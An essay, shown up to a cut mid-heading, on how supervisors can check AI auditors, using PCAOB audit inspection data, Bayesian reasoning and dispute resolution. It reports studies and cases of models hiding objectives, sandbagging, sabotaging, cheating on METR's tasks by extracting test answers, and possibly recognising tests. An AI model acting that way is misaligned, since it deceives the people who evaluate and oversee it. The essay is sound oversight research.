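The PCAOB's inspectors record a "Part I.A deficiency" when they believe that a firm signed its opinion on a client's accounts or internal controls over financial reporting without enough appropriate evidence. *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (PCAOB, 2026) gives an example from a consumer goods company. Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that some business units used to record revenue, and one of its samples was too small.

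The board published its latest reports on the six largest firms on 13 August 2026. The table gives the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
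| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Across all the firms the board inspected, the rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Auditors of brokerage firms do much worse. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they chose in 2025.

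The 8% doesn't measure the share of wrong opinions, because the board mostly picks audits it considers risky and reads only part of each one. Of the 64 Deloitte audits, inspectors chose 48 for their risk and 12 at random, and a special team chose the other four. All three deficient audits were among those picked for risk. None of the 12 random ones had such a deficiency, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate as high as 22% (if 22% of audits were deficient, 12 random picks would all be clean about 5% of the time).

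An opinion can be correct even if the auditor gathered too little evidence for it. The board's inspectors often cannot tell whether it is, because they see only what the auditor kept and what the client published. They did not classify any of the Deloitte opinions as incorrect. A careful auditor can also produce a tidy file and a wrong opinion if the client provides false records.

The rate also depends on how strict the inspectors are. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that chance alone explains the fall in the Big Four's rate from 20% to 8%. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. The post suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed findings that staff had drafted, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process. Ernst &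 Young attributes the improvement to its $1 billion investment in technology and staff. By contrast, Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that an international survey of audit regulators found a slight rise in 2025 in the share of inspected audits with at least one finding.

A supervisor of AI auditors could avoid some of this confusion by publishing the results for randomly chosen audits separately from the rest. It should also publish how many draft findings it withdrew after the auditor objected, so that outsiders can tell whether results improved because audits got better or because inspectors became more lenient.

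### Repeating the work

Files contain only what the auditor wrote down. To catch a test that the auditor ran badly or never ran, the supervisor needs a second auditor with the same access to repeat part of the work, which is called re-performance. The surprise back-checks in Gujarat did this for pollution readings. For AI, the supervisor would choose tests at random, without warning the auditor, and have them rerun on the same version of the model, which the company would have to keep. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be automated and reproducible wherever feasible, which would make these checks much cheaper.

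For judgements, the supervisor can find out how much a verdict depends on who wrote it. It gives several auditors the same evidence and has each write a verdict without seeing the others'. Some of their agreement will be luck. If two auditors each accept 90% of a company's claims, they would agree on 82% of the claims even if their choices were unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

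kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With 91% observed agreement, kappa is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5, which is much weaker agreement than 91% suggests. Even perfect agreement would not prove the auditors right, since people who learned the same methods at the same few organisations tend to miss the same things. At least one of the auditors should therefore come from a different background.

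### Registering the method in advance

An auditor who decides how to score a test after seeing the results can drift towards the convenient answer without meaning to. To prevent this, the auditor can give the supervisor a dated plan before testing starts. The plan should list the model versions, the tests, the number of attempts, how ambiguous results will be treated and what result would change the verdict. The company should not see the test questions. Some of the most important findings are unexpected, so the auditor may depart from the plan, but has to record and explain each departure.

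*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) is a good example of such discipline. Before trying a detection technique on models that other researchers had trained to have a hidden behaviour, the researchers registered two conditions. A model had to show the behaviour in more than 50% of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than an ordinary model, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 models met both conditions, and the technique worked on all 7. Because the researchers had fixed the conditions beforehand, nobody can accuse them of excluding the other six because the technique failed on them. But the result covers only models whose hidden behaviour is strong and easy to trigger.

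### Trials with a planted flaw

Inspectors can test an auditor by planting a flaw themselves, because they then know what the auditor should find. The best-known example is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic.

Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the automated judges that grade a model's answers during training, at the expense of what users wanted. They taught it 52 invented biases of these judges, such as giving any recipe a higher score if it included chocolate, and then trained it to hide its objective when asked. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three teams had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and samples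 of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model queries and read its replies, and it failed despite extensive efforts.

The three winning teams had both the model's weights and the training data, so the trial cannot separate the effects of the two, although it is often cited as proof that auditors need to look inside the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, attributes much of the teams' success to the training data. With only four teams in the trial, differences in skill could also have mattered.

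Human teams cannot repeat an auditing exercise once they know the answer, so in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic researchers had an AI agent try many times to find a model's hidden objective. It succeeded in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. A second auditor who repeats an audit may therefore miss a real flaw that the original auditor found.

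A supervisor should want to know an auditor's detection rate because two auditors can both write "we found no hidden objective" and provide very different amounts of evidence. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden objective. If an auditor who catches 13% of such objectives finds nothing, the chance that the model has one falls only from 10% to 8.8%. If an auditor who catches 90% finds nothing, it falls to 1.1%.

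A trial by the UK's AI Security Institute and others went much worse for the auditors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on tests. The other three were honest, though two of them had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as switching languages. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one model correctly. It suspected all three honest models and said it was confident that only Cedar, which was sandbagging, was fit to deploy. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, the team identified Cedar as a sandbagger but still classified only two of the five correctly.

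Two successors appeared in early 2026:

- Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own audit procedure on three models that sabotaged the company's work and two that did not. A researcher working with an automated auditor identified all five within two hours. The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because incriminating examples got lost in averages over about 2,100 transcripts. None of the saboteurs had been trained to evade the audit.
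- Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts, and the best extra tool raised this to 58%. On the hardest group of models it averaged 22.2%. Some tools made it worse by sending it after false leads.

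Inspectors should read the most suspicious transcripts themselves instead of relying on an auditor's average scores, and they should not take an impressive list of tools as evidence of skill.

### What planted flaws cannot show

A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a narrow behaviour into a model changes a small part of it in ways that researchers can often interpret, while a natural flaw could be more diffuse. A planted flaw can also be harder to find, because the team that plants it is trying to hide it. Nobody yet knows which effect is larger for the flaws that matter most.

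The auditors also know they are in a trial, and people who expect a hidden flaw search harder than people who have cleared ten models in a row. A supervisor could slip a flawed model into routine work, but this would require the company's help and would be hard to hide from an auditor who can read the company's internal records. The supervisor should also include clean models, because otherwise an auditor who condemns every model would get a perfect score.

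Small trials also produce weak statistics. An auditor who finds the flaw in five models out of five might still have a true detection rate as low as 55%, since an auditor with that rate would find all five about 5% of the time. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate any rate from their ten models and single team. A supervisor would need to collect results over years and keep replacing models whose flaws have become known.

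The outcome also depends on the auditor's resources. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to do three auditing tasks and varied the resources each network had. More queries and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals for estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Internal access was decisive for detecting a developer passing off the response to one query as the response to another. These were simulations, many of them on tiny models, so their exact trade-offs won't carry over to an audit of Anthropic or OpenAI. But a supervisor should at least run each trial with the access the auditor will have in practice, because otherwise a pass will be weak evidence about the real audit.

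Finally, a trial tests whether someone can find a fault in a model. Much of an audit concerns security, management and the company's reasoning, and nobody has built a comparable trial for those.

### How AI verdicts go wrong

Inspectors who know the common errors in audits will know better where to look. One is weak elicitation, or failing to draw out what a model can do. In the sandbagging trial, prompting did not reliably reveal Cedar's abilities, but training it on a single correct example did. The team ran out of time before trying the same method on the other sandbagging model, which hid its hacking skill. When an auditor reports that a model can't do something, an inspector should ask how hard the auditor tried and whether the score was still rising with more effort when the auditor stopped.

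A test may also fail to measure what its name suggests. Anthropic's researchers built an agent that writes tests for particular behaviours, and checked its tests on models with and without each behaviour. The tests distinguished the two in 88% of runs. That is a good result, but an auditor who skipped this check would not know which tests were in the other 12%. Inspectors can ask auditors to show, in the same way, that a test gives a different result when the danger is present.

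Models may behave better when they recognise a test. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how easy it was to distinguish test transcripts from real use. The realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the automated tester had real instructions, tools and code to work with. The models cheated about as often as before, so more realism does not always change the result. An auditor can check whether it does by running a sample of tests in both an artificial and a realistic version.

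Audit results also become outdated. Brundage and colleagues want a verdict to expire automatically when its main assumptions no longer hold, and want new releases and serious incidents to trigger fresh reviews. An inspector can check whether the system has changed by comparing the version the auditor tested with the version in use.

The audit's scope may also be too narrow to support the conclusion that readers draw. Goyal and colleagues point out that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack investigated seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. Their answers could all be correct and still leave out something important. Inspectors should check that the summary's conclusions don't go beyond what the auditor examined.

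### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model often cheated. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

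The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose, for example, that a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the evaluator discards those attempts and keeps the other five. The model falls short of the 50% mark only under the first rule. Each rule also has a weakness. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success treats finding a loophole as the same skill as doing the work. When METR discarded such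 attempts, it lost all its data on several of its most informative long tasks.

METR said it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the problem to a scale that reads 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you put boots on, which is a good reason to stop trusting the scale.

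Even so, METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI also had to approve the post. METR said it had not changed any conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR said the public should therefore not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

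An inspector reviewing this work should ask:

1. Did METR choose the scoring rule before it saw the results? Counting cheating as failure was already its standard method, so 11.3 hours was not a figure picked afterwards.
2. How much cheating did METR miss? A second reader should classify a random sample of attempts without seeing METR's labels. Any undetected cheating would have counted as success and made even 11.3 hours too high.
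3. Did the tests encourage the cheating? METR thinks that prompts and task wording can affect it. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the disputed tasks would show which ones the model can do honestly.
4. How many tasks decide the answer? If removing two or three of them moves the estimate by a day or more, the verdict should not depend on it.
5. Are OpenAI's benchmark scores any better? The inspector needs the underlying transcripts, because the model may have cheated on those tests as well.
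6. What result would have led METR to the opposite verdict? METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour, and said that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less. That is reasonable, because a model could be learning to hide. But an auditor who can find some comfort in bad behaviour should say in advance which findings would count as dangerous.

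METR does well on the first question, and it let readers see the problem by publishing all three figures. The fifth question raises the most serious doubt about its conclusion. Without the time horizon, METR's case rested on a trend and on scores from the company under evaluation, and a trend is least useful for detecting a model that departs from it. An inspector could reasonably accept the conclusion as METR's best judgement, but should not let anyone cite it as a measurement.

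## Finding out what the disagreement is about

A competent scientist may reject an audit's verdict even when inspectors find no fault in the audit. Before deciding who is right, someone has to find out what the scientist and the auditor disagree about. If the auditor calls a risk low and the scientist wants to stop the release, they may accept all the same facts and test results and differ only over how much risk is tolerable, in which case more testing would not help.

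### Five kinds of dispute

Suppose an auditor reports that a model broke into a test server in 3 of 100 attempts and concludes that the company can release it. A scientist at the company objects. The objection could take any of these forms:

| What they dispute | In this example | Who can settle it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | The scientist counts five successes in the logs | Anyone with access who can read the logs | Check the records or rerun the test |
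| Validity of a measurement | The scientist thinks the model recognised the test and held back | Testing specialists from neither organisation | Vary the test and see whether the result changes |
| Inference from agreed evidence | Both trust the 3%, but the scientist thinks real attackers would do much better | A panel of AI and security specialists who see all the evidence | Written reasons and separate probability estimates |
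| Acceptable risk | Both expect a 1% chance of a serious attack, which the scientist finds too high | Officials who answer to the people at risk | A public limit, set before the dispute |
| Authority to decide | The scientist thinks the safety team, not the product team, should decide | Whoever interprets the contract, policy or law | Read the rule; ask an arbitrator or court if it is unclear |

A neutral person can sort a dispute by putting questions to both sides in order:

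1. What does each side believe that the other denies? Each writes it in one sentence, with the model version, the date and the conditions.
2. Could a log, a document or a repeated test settle it? If so, they disagree about facts.
3. If both accept the recorded result, do both think the test measured the right thing? If not, they disagree about the measurement.
4. If both accept the test, how likely does each think serious harm is, and what evidence would change that estimate substantially? Different estimates point to a dispute over inference.
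5. If the estimates are close, what would each side do? Different answers point to a dispute over acceptable risk.
6. Who does each side think is entitled to make the decision?

Writing down the disputed sentence can settle a disagreement at once. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its threshold for AI research and development could be read to mean either that AI doubles the rate at which AI capabilities improve or that it doubles researchers' productivity. In April it specified that it meant the rate of capability improvement. Until then, two scientists who agreed about a model could still have argued about whether it had crossed the threshold, because they read the threshold differently.

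Most disputes involve several of these disagreements. It makes sense to settle the facts first, because a corrected log may change everyone's view of the rest. The exception is authority, which the parties can settle before the audit starts.

Both sides also have reasons to misdescribe a dispute. A company may present a question of acceptable risk as a technical one so that its own scientists get to answer it. An auditor who opposes a release on principle may attack a sound test. Asking each side what evidence would change its mind helps expose both tactics, because someone who cannot name any probably disagrees for reasons other than the evidence.

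### Why scientists cannot set the risk limit alone

Scientists can estimate how likely a release is to cause a disaster, but the estimate does not determine whether anyone should accept that chance. A 1% chance of killing 1,000 people and a 0.001% chance of killing a million both amount to ten expected deaths. Many people would still fear the larger disaster more, and no experiment could prove them wrong. The danger is also shared by people who have never used the model, while the company earns money from the release.

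Values affect how much evidence a scientist should demand. The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that we need more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug would do far more harm. An auditor makes the same kind of value judgment when deciding that the evidence is strong enough to clear a model.

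Scientists should still advise on the limit, especially on whether anyone can measure it. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When a limit is that hard to measure, whoever judges whether a model has crossed it also strongly influences how much risk the public bears.

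Whoever can rewrite the limit has even more power. In May Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying the new version better tracked the danger it was concerned about. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) accepts that the new focus, models that replace scarce human experts, is a reasonable main scenario, but worries that other routes are being neglected. He expects AI companies to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending decision. That higher bar is sensible for disputes too, because a company that could loosen the limit halfway through would win any argument about acceptable risk.

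### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report

In its sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic considered eight ways in which the model's own actions might contribute to a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR's March 2026 review separates three questions that a single verdict would combine: whether Anthropic presented the evidence clearly and completely, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with the claim, given other evidence as well.

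These are the ratings that METR gave the main claims in the version it received on 11 February:

| Anthropic's claim | Information | Rigour | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Sufficient | Significant issues | Agree |
| Anthropic's training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Significant issues | Mostly agree |
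| Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Sufficient | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The model's limits make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards | Sufficient | Significant issues | Agree |

METR agreed with the factual claim that Anthropic had looked for dangerous goals and found no evidence of them. But it was uncertain whether the model could have hidden such goals, which determines how strongly the finding suggests that there were none. Quoting only the agreement would omit this serious doubt about the measurement.

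METR also graded each objection as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change Anthropic's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not affect the main conclusion. A critical issue probably affects the main conclusion. METR found no critical issues.

A weakness of this scale is that a large gap in the company's argument can count as merely "significant" if METR has other reasons to believe the conclusion. In its later review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR wrote that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have called some issues critical. An auditor should first grade the objections using only the company's evidence, and then say separately what else changed its mind.

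#### Whether the model recognised the tests

METR's main objection was that Opus 4.6 might have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic had generated new scenarios for each run and set traps, such as checking whether the model would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. METR expected models to recognise such scenarios as artificial, and wanted Anthropic to measure how often this happened and whether it changed the model's behaviour.

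METR also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. While measuring the time horizons of two models, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. These counts are only loosely comparable, because METR used different infrastructure and methods of detecting cheating for the two models. On another set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR acknowledged that none of this comes close to a coherent plan to cause harm, but an assessment that misses ordinary cheating might also miss something worse.

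This dispute is about validity, and experiments could narrow it. Testers could compare how the model behaves in scenarios it recognises as tests and in those it believes are real. METR also suggested reserving some assessment methods that Anthropic would never use to improve its models, so that a good score could not simply reflect practice.

#### What the model could do

The other major objection was about the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But three had at first said this was likely, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic counted all five as "no" only after following up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, but was very unsure how much.

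METR also wanted predictions that a test could prove wrong, such as which long tasks the model would fail. And it thought Anthropic had not tried hard enough to draw out the model's ability to hide its reasoning, for instance by training the model to hide it.

METR still agreed with the overall conclusion, partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. That is good evidence that the model doesn't cause trouble at every opportunity, but much weaker evidence that it isn't waiting for a rare one, which is the possibility that makes test recognition worrying.

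### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic replied mostly by answering questions in private and revising its report. METR asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points. When an answer removed an objection, METR marked the issue as resolved by private correspondence. For example, Anthropic explained why Opus 4.6 refused fewer safety research tasks than earlier models, and METR dropped its objection. The review does not include the explanation.

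A developer's answer can ease one of an auditor's concerns and raise another. Anthropic told METR that its own experiments on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

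Private correspondence settles facts quickly, but scientists outside the company can't check the answer, so the company should publish it whenever it can. Anthropic did this after METR asked for the model's score on a test of misbehaviour so rare that testers would miss it. Anthropic first confirmed privately that the score was low, then added information to its March version, and METR removed the issue.

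The revisions also changed one rating. METR had objected that Anthropic's argument about training focused on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, even though misaligned goals could also arise at other stages. After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped the objection and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on that claim. METR (2026) still recommends its review of the February version, which covers the report as METR first received it. This is good practice, because a company that fixes its argument after expert criticism has not shown that it could have found the problems itself.

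Anthropic has said less in public. Its log of policy changes, updated to 26 May, contains no reply to METR's objections. Anthropic came closest to replying in its August risk report, where it argued that models' recognition of tests only partially undermines its alignment assessments. thezvi disagrees. He thinks recognition would undermine those assessments much more if a model were dangerously misaligned, and he is right that this is the case that matters.

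Anthropic's August report downgraded the safety verdict the company had given itself in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. thezvi explains that Anthropic's arguments pointed to "very low" risk from misalignment, but that it chose "low" because of greater uncertainty. This does not show that METR's criticism caused the change.

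### The reviews of October 2025 and May 2026

METR's first such review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR agreed with one of Anthropic's three key claims and mostly agreed with the other two. It doubted that Anthropic could rule out test recognition, but was less concerned because Opus 4's abilities were very limited. By March 2026 the model under review was more capable, and METR thought Anthropic had shown too little about the limits of the model's abilities.

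METR checked facts more systematically in 2025. It gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability, and asked the company to let its employees read the answers. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. By publication it had done only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

This questioning uncovered a mistake that debate about the model's motives could not have uncovered. Anthropic first replied that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide its motives. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

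During the 2025 review, the number of significant issues fell from six to three, and the number of minor ones fell from 17 to nine. METR did not list what it had removed, so readers could not tell whether Anthropic had fixed its argument or METR had softened its criticism. METR's 2026 reviews do list such changes.

The May 2026 review concerned a different argument, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. One dispute was about facts. One of the five employees Anthropic followed up with never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that employee as a "no". METR treated this as a significant issue in its original review, but dropped it from the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), because it expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

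Even with the count corrected, the survey was not a good measurement. The lowest answer an employee could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people write any percentage. It had also seen summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with the five employees, and found no reason to think there had been strong pressure.

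METR was disputing an inference when it objected that AI could speed up research before fully automating it. As an example, METR described AI doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews. The two disagreed about facts, measurements and inferences, and METR did not say whether a "very low" risk was acceptable. METR also had no authority over the models. Anthropic (2025) called the first review a pilot of a possible accountability process, and Opus 4.6 was already public when METR reviewed it. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. thezvi notes that the Trust had not requested an external review of the August report.

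### Choosing between experts without being one

Someone who has to act on a dispute, such as a minister or a company director, may be unable to judge the technical arguments. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman identified five kinds of evidence that a non-expert can use: the experts' arguments, their interests and biases, their past record, assessments of their competence, and the opinions of other experts.

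A director may not understand how a model could hide its reasoning, but can see whether one side answers the other's objections. Goldman warned that a quick, smooth answer may reflect debating skill instead of knowledge, so written exchanges are safer than a hearing, where the better speaker may win.

Counting experts is less useful when their opinions depend on one another. Goldman gave the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says, so a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion. AI evaluators are more independent than that, but a fifth evaluator who ran the same test as the first four deserves much less weight than a second evaluator who used a different test from the first.

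Formal qualifications are little help in judging competence for now, because AI auditing has no established examination or licence. Competence also depends on the question. METR did not investigate deeply whether AI would automate AI research before other dangerous kinds of research, saying it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. A biologist who disagreed with METR on that point would deserve a careful hearing, even with no auditing experience.

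An expert's interests matter most when the expert speaks against them. A company scientist who holds shares could lose money by warning against a release, and an auditor who depends on the company for access could lose that access by giving a harsh verdict. Such criticism therefore deserves more weight than reassurance from the same people.

An expert's track record can be the best evidence of whom to believe, if outsiders can check it. Goldman's example was a solar eclipse, which only an astronomer can predict but anyone can confirm on the day. Catastrophes are too rare to provide such a record, but predictions about what the next model will be able to do could provide one. METR has asked for predictions that tests could prove wrong, and a few years of these would also help non-experts see who tends to be right.

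Past failures also matter. Anthropic argues that its monitoring would probably reveal seriously misbehaving models. thezvi replies that in one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. He adds that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. A director can understand that objection without technical training.

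### Whether to split the difference

Philosophers have long discussed how two equally informed and able people should respond when they disagree. David Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who each calculate in their heads what each person owes for a restaurant meal. One gets $43 and the other $45. If both have been equally reliable in the past, neither has good reason to favour their own answer, and both should become much less confident. Philosophers call this the equal-weight view.

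In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Adam Elga (2007) defends the equal weight view, which holds that two people who are equally likely to be right should give each other's judgments the same weight as their own. Someone who always sided with themselves in such disagreements could eventually conclude that they were the better judge by counting each one as the other person's mistake, without ever checking who was right.

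Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference ignores the evidence the two people started with. If that evidence strongly supports one conclusion and one of them has misread it, the error gets as much influence as the correct reading. *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) sets out his total-evidence view, that each person should consider both the original evidence and the fact that a capable person disagrees. Christensen answers that neither person can fairly use the disputed reasoning to show that the other is less reliable. Both have a point, because the evidence still matters when someone misreads it, but the person who misread it usually feels as sure as the person who read it correctly.

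An auditor and a scientist seldom have the same evidence or experience. Anthropic let its technical employees read the redacted text of the Opus 4.6 report, which outside scientists could not see. Company scientists may also have spent months with the model, while the auditor has seen it for weeks but may have tested several companies' models. Their incentives differ too. Giving their opinions equal weight would ignore these differences.

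Elga's version applies even when one side is more reliable than the other. It tells people to ask how likely each side was to be right, judged before the dispute and without using the disputed reasoning. But he notes that people who disagree about one difficult question often disagree about many related ones, and so never considered each other equally reliable. A scientist who thinks models recognise when they are being tested will probably distrust most of the auditor's other results. The two cannot agree on whose record is better, so someone else has to judge.

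The right approach depends on how well whoever is settling the disagreement can assess the evidence. A director who cannot assess it has to rely on each side's access, incentives and record. A panel of specialists with full access should read the evidence itself, as Kelly recommends, and write down its view before learning which opinion came from the auditor. METR did something similar in its May 2026 review, weighing the evidence itself without deferring to Anthropic or compromising with it.

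### A calculation with two opinions

Suppose 5% of systems like the disputed one are dangerous. The auditor flags 80% of the dangerous systems, and the scientist warns about 60% of them. Each also raises false alarms about 10% of the safe systems. These rates are illustrative, as nobody knows the real ones.

Among 10,000 such systems, 500 are dangerous and 9,500 are safe. Only the auditor warns in 160 of the dangerous cases (500 × 0.8 × 0.4) and 855 of the safe ones (9,500 × 0.1 × 0.9), so the chance of danger in those cases is 160 out of 1,015, or 15.8%. Only the scientist warns in 60 dangerous cases and 855 safe ones, where the chance of danger is 6.6%.

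| Auditor | Scientist | Chance of danger if their judgements are independent | Chance if the scientist adds no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns | Warns | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| Warns | Does not warn | 15.8% | 29.6% |
| Clears | Warns | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| Clears | Does not warn | 0.5% | 1.2% |

The probability that the system is dangerous rises from 5% to 6.6%, even though the more reliable of the two cleared it, because the scientist's warning is stronger evidence here than the auditor's clearance. The warning is six times as common for dangerous systems as for safe ones (60% against 10%), while the clearance is only 4.5 times as common for safe systems as for dangerous ones (90% against 20%). Whether 6.6% is enough to hold a release depends on how much risk is acceptable, which has to be decided separately from the calculation.

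Multiplying the rates is valid only if the auditor's and the scientist's errors are independent. Among dangerous systems, the scientist must be equally likely to warn whether or not the auditor has caught the danger. Among safe systems, the scientist must be equally likely to raise a false alarm whether or not the auditor has raised one. These conditions fail if both rely on the same test, because if one misses a danger, the other probably will too. The true figure would then be much higher than 0.5%, and two clearances would be much less reassuring.

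In the extreme case, the scientist has done no separate work and only repeats the auditor's evidence. The scientist's lower level of concern then adds no information about the system, and the chance of danger stays at 29.6%, almost twice what it was before the auditor's warning. But a scientist who rereads the same file and finds a mistake in it has added information. The director therefore needs to ask what the scientist's disagreement is based on, rather than just count it as a second opinion.

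Incentives also change these probabilities. A scientist who is afraid to speak up might warn about only 20% of dangerous systems and 2% of safe ones. If the auditor warns and this scientist stays silent, the chance of danger is 25.6% instead of 15.8%, because silence from this scientist is only weak evidence of safety. If the auditor clears the system and this scientist warns, the chance is 10.5% instead of 6.6%.

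Averaging an auditor's and a scientist's estimates can give a badly wrong answer when the two have seen different evidence. If both start with a 5% estimate of the probability of danger, and each then finds independent evidence that raises their estimate to 20%, the average is 20%, but combining the evidence gives about 54%.

The starting estimate of how many such systems are dangerous matters as much as anyone's reliability. If only 1% are dangerous, a warning from the auditor and silence from the scientist mean a 3.5% chance that this one is, not 15.8%. The two may therefore agree about every test and still reach very different conclusions from different starting estimates, so each should write down an estimate before seeing the results.

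## Giving scientists a formal way to dissent

A dissent is a scientist's recorded disagreement with a verdict or with a decision based on it. *Stifling Dissent*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), compares US government agencies and distinguishes channels that only make leaders aware of a dissent from those that investigate it and reach a conclusion. Agencies whose disputes are mainly technical tend to have the investigating kind. AI audits need that kind too, because someone can usually check a scientist's claim that a test failed or that a log contradicts the verdict.

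### The Challenger launch

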